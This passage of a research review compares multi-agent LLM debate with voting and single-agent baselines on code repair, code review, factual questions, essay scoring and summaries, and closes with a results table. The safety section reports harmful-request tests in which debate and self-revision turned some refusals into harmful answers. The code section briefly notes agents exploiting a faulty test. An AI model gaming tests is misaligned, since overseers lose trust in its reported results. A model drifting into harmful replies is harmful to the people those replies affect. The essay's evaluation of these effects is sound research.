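Removing the debate lowered the score to 37.2%, a loss of 21 issues, but also removed model calls that the system could have used for further attempts. Considering only one path through the program lowered the score more, to 31.4%. Much of the system's success therefore came from generating several possible locations for the fault. A useful control would keep all the paths and have the agents vote on them and on the plans without discussion.

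The design of *SWE-Debate* allows the search procedure to run tests after each edit, but the researchers could not get the test environment working and left it out of the experiments. The results therefore measure how much debate helps when the agents cannot run the code.

### When the program can be run

*From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) describes TraceRepair, which combines debate with program execution. The system adds logging statements to the faulty program, runs the failing tests and records the values of important variables. Three agents then propose patches. One favors protective checks, one traces how the wrong value arose, and one compares the code with its specification.

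The system runs every patch and scores it 0 if the program does not build, 1 if it builds but fails a test, and 2 if it passes every test. It immediately accepts a patch that scores 2. The agents debate only if every patch fails. They criticize one another's patches, using the test results and recorded values, and write new ones. The debate lasts at most three rounds, and a judge then makes a final attempt.

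In this design, the agents' arguments serve only as suggestions for what to try next. Debate cannot overrule a passing test or get a failing patch accepted, so agents that agree on a wrong answer do little harm beyond wasting attempts.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceRepair correctly fixed 392 of 673 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, when told which line was faulty. When all the systems used the older GPT-3.5, TraceRepair fixed 224 bugs. RepairAgent, a single tool-using agent, fixed 164, and REINFIX, which looks up earlier fixes for similar bugs, fixed 241. TraceRepair's totals reflect the recorded values and repeated sampling as well as the debate.

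In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, all five debate methods did worst on code except AgentVerse, which runs the programs it writes. This also suggests that running code matters more than discussing it. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes adding planners and reviewers to a conversation from giving a programmer the results of running the code. It cites an analysis of 1,642 multi-agent runs in which 13.2% of the failures were mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action. An agent that repairs code from test results has fewer conversations that can go wrong, though it can still misread an error message.

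Some discussion is still necessary even when the code can be run. A patch can pass weak tests without fixing the fault, so two of TraceRepair's developers inspected each passing patch by hand before counting it as correct. The problem was more serious in Vaid's experiments, where agents exploited a faulty test. There is also no test for many important qualities of a program, such as whether other people can maintain it.

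Code review deals with some of those qualities, and the newest results on it conflict. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems at writing review comments and revising code in response to comments. When revising code from human comments, one single-agent method produced patches with significantly fewer problems than those of the multi-agent Hydra Reviewer on 14 of 18 dimensions. The paper finds no clear advantage in dividing expertise among agents.

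*Adversarial Review* (2026) instead tested reviewers that must disagree in a structured way and support their objections with evidence. This method scored highest on all three of the paper's code benchmarks, ahead of self-revision, one reviewer, two reviewers and another multi-agent method called MARS. The two papers tested different things, since a team of specialists doesn't have to disagree. *Adversarial Review* gives some support to structured objections, but it did not compare them with a larger number of independent attempts.

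Reviewers also differ in what they can check. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model writes a program and another reviews it without tests or execution results. This is closer to ordinary debate than TraceRepair is, because the reviewer has to rely on its own reading of the code. To find out when execution makes debate unnecessary, researchers could give the same agents the same number of calls with and without test results, and compare debate with independent attempts in each case.

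### Questions about facts and common sense

Answers to factual and commonsense questions usually count as correct if they match an answer key. Debate did better on these questions than in mathematics, but not consistently. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the best debate with Qwen beat the vote by 1 to 3 points on medicine, formal logic, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate on three of the four. These figures use the best of nine debates, so small gains could be due to luck. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, all ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA after debating.

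Giving Qwen agents different professions had a similarly mixed effect. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% by voting, a difference of about five questions. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 94% by voting but 80% after two rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers.

The matched comparison in *When Debate Helps* offers better evidence for debate. On GPQA's science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 52.3% with debate and 49.1% with a vote over 20 answers. OLMo-3-7B scored 39.3% with debate and 35.6% with the vote. Over all eight tests, Qwen averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with the vote. Most of that difference came from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven tests, debate's average advantage was 0.8 points. OLMo did slightly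 worse on the morality questions after debate.

The paper also tested whether the gain came from the discussion or from the final decision, by using the same procedure, a vote followed by a judge, to choose answers after each round. This raised average accuracy from 76.1% to only 76.5% when applied to the first answers, but to 78.5% after three rounds of debate. Choosing better among the first answers was therefore not enough to produce the full gain. But three rounds of debate also use four times as many responses as the first answers, so the further gain may come from the extra computation rather than the discussion.

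Another experiment gives clearer evidence that agents respond to reasons. The researchers took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length and removed every mention of the answers. They then showed an agent a single explanation and measured how likely it was to choose each option. Both models were more likely to choose the right answer after a correct explanation than after an incorrect one, on both GPQA and a revised version of MMLU. An agent that only counted votes would have responded to both kinds of explanation in the same way. This explains how debate can help on such questions, although an agent in a real debate also sees how many peers support each answer.

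### Preferences, essays and summaries

Human preference labels are a less certain standard than an answer key. In Choi and colleagues' test, the correct response is whichever of two replies a person preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. A single agent scored 48% with Qwen and 44% with Llama, voting scored 49% and 50%, and the best debates scored 51% and 54%. Because all these scores are close to chance, the gains provide little evidence about whether debate helps a model understand what people want.

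Debate results can be checked more firmly when the correct answers are known. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had models infer unstated features of products, such as a shoe's heel height, from a picture and a short text, using a dataset of 1,610 labeled items. When two copies of GPT-4o debated, their scores rose by 0.2 to 3 points over the first one or two rounds, depending on the type of product. Later rounds did not help, and the agents often agreed on wrong labels. Huang and Caragea suggest that each agent gave too much weight to the other's advice.

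Essay scoring is closer to the work supervisors would like to delegate. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) used a format in which an advocate describes an essay's strengths, a skeptic describes its weaknesses, and a judge scores it. Trained human raters supplied reference scores, but the researchers set aside the judge's final scores and asked GPT-5-mini to grade the quality of the two arguments.

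Keramati and colleagues compared those grades with the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini had assigned to its own words. The best confidence measures correlated with the overall grade at 0.32 to 0.38 for the advocate and about 0.2 for the skeptic. A supervisor could use these measures to choose what to read closely, but they would be a weak guide to the skeptic's arguments. The result also depends on how another model graded the reasoning, and it does not show whether the debate brings essay scores closer to human raters' scores.

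Free-form text has no discrete answers to count, so an ordinary majority vote is impossible. Choi and colleagues tested debate on summaries of news articles and scored them with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. On the version that counts individual words, the best single agent scored 27.6, and the best agent after one, two and three rounds of debate scored 26.9, 27.7 and 28.3. On a version that also depends on word order, three rounds of debate scored slightly below the single agent.

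These differences are too small to support a conclusion. The measure is also crude, because a summary that copied the reference but reversed a crucial fact would score higher than an accurate summary in different words. A better test for oversight would be to have people check each claim in the summary against the article and count the errors that remained after debate.

### When debate makes unsafe replies more likely

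In most tests, agents that read one another's work look for one correct answer, but on harmful requests they have to decide whether to answer at all. Yang and colleagues gave models two sets of harmful requests without any instruction about safety. In the debates, a judge chose the final reply. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each final reply as harmful or harmless.

Attack success increased when a single Qwen2.5-3B agent revised its own replies. Nearly twice as many replies changed from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. Yang and colleagues describe models that first refused, explained the refusal, and then tried to be more helpful by answering. Debate among copies of the model also increased attack success, but by less.

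Every Qwen2.5 model tested from 1.5B to 7B parameters gave harmful replies more often after debate than when answering once directly, but the 14B model did so less often. The larger agents usually refused from the start, so the others had few harmful replies to copy. Even so, one harmful first reply was sometimes enough to produce a harmful result. With the 3B model, two debates ended in harmful replies although every agent had started with a safe one.

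In this study's safety tests, debates among Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B usually became about as safe as the safest participant, and the Qwen and Llama pair became safer still over several rounds. In mathematics, the same mixtures scored below Qwen, their strongest member. Yang and colleagues explain that the strongest model in mathematics could usually solve whatever the others could, while the safest model sometimes answered a request that a less safe model refused, then changed its reply after reading the refusal.

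*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* found that mixing models improved existing debate methods. However, a mixed debate can do better than a debate among copies of one model and still do worse than its best member alone. Whether mixing is worthwhile depends on how often another participant is right when the best one is wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not reproduce the safety benefit of mixing models. They followed Yang and colleagues' general set-up and used the same pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but consensus-seeking debate raised the attack success rate to 20–23%, compared with about 14% for each model alone with the same two calls. Differences in the prompts or the final judge may explain the different results. Until someone repeats the tests with the prompts and judge held constant, mixing models is not a dependable safeguard.

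Chen and colleagues' near-zero attack success rate for collaborative debate suggests that instructions matter more than the mixture of models, since the models were the same. To help interpret this result, a simple control could skip the debate and refuse whenever either model's first reply is a refusal. If this control had an equally low attack success rate and refused the same number of harmless requests, the debate would add nothing.

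### The main comparisons

The table gives the debate result first and the baseline second. "Saturated" means that recent models answer nearly every question on the test correctly, and "nearly saturated" means that the best models have reached about 90%. "Same budget" means the same number of responses or calls, without counting the text that agents had to read.

| Domain and test | Debate design | Baseline | Result | Model size | Same budget? |
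|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: GSM8K (saturated) | Collaborative | Best single model | 90.6% vs. 90.8% | 7B and 8B | Yes |
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 (nearly saturated) | Collaborative | Best single model | 20.0% vs. 13.3% | 7B and 8B | Yes |
| Mathematics: MATH500 (nearly saturated) | Consensus-seeking, 8 agents | Vote over 16 answers | 80.2% vs. 81.3% | 7B | Yes |
| Mathematics: checking olympiad answers | Five checking roles and an acceptance rule | One judge | 92.5% vs. 55.1% of accepted answers right | GPT-5.2, size undisclosed | No |
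| Code: SWE-bench Verified | Debate over fault locations and plans | Same system without debate | 41.4% vs. 37.2% | DeepSeek-V3, 671B | No |
| Code: Defects4J | Debate with test results | Looking up earlier fixes | 224 vs. 241 bugs fixed | GPT-3.5, size undisclosed | No |
| Text: GPQA (nearly saturated) | Consensus-seeking, 4 agents | Vote over 20 answers | 52.3% vs. 49.1% | 4B | Yes |
| Text: CommonsenseQA | Best of nine consensus-seeking versions | Vote over 5 answers | 85.7% vs. 83.0%; 75.7% vs. 78.0% | 7B; 8B | No |
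| Text: news summaries | Consensus-seeking, 3 rounds | Best single agent | ROUGE of 28.3 vs. 27.6 | 7B | No |
| Safety: harmful requests | Consensus-seeking | Safer single model | 23.2% vs. 15.3% attack success | 7B and 8B | Yes |
| Safety: harmful requests | Collaborative | Safer single model | 0.3% vs. 15.3% attack success | 7B and 8B | Yes |
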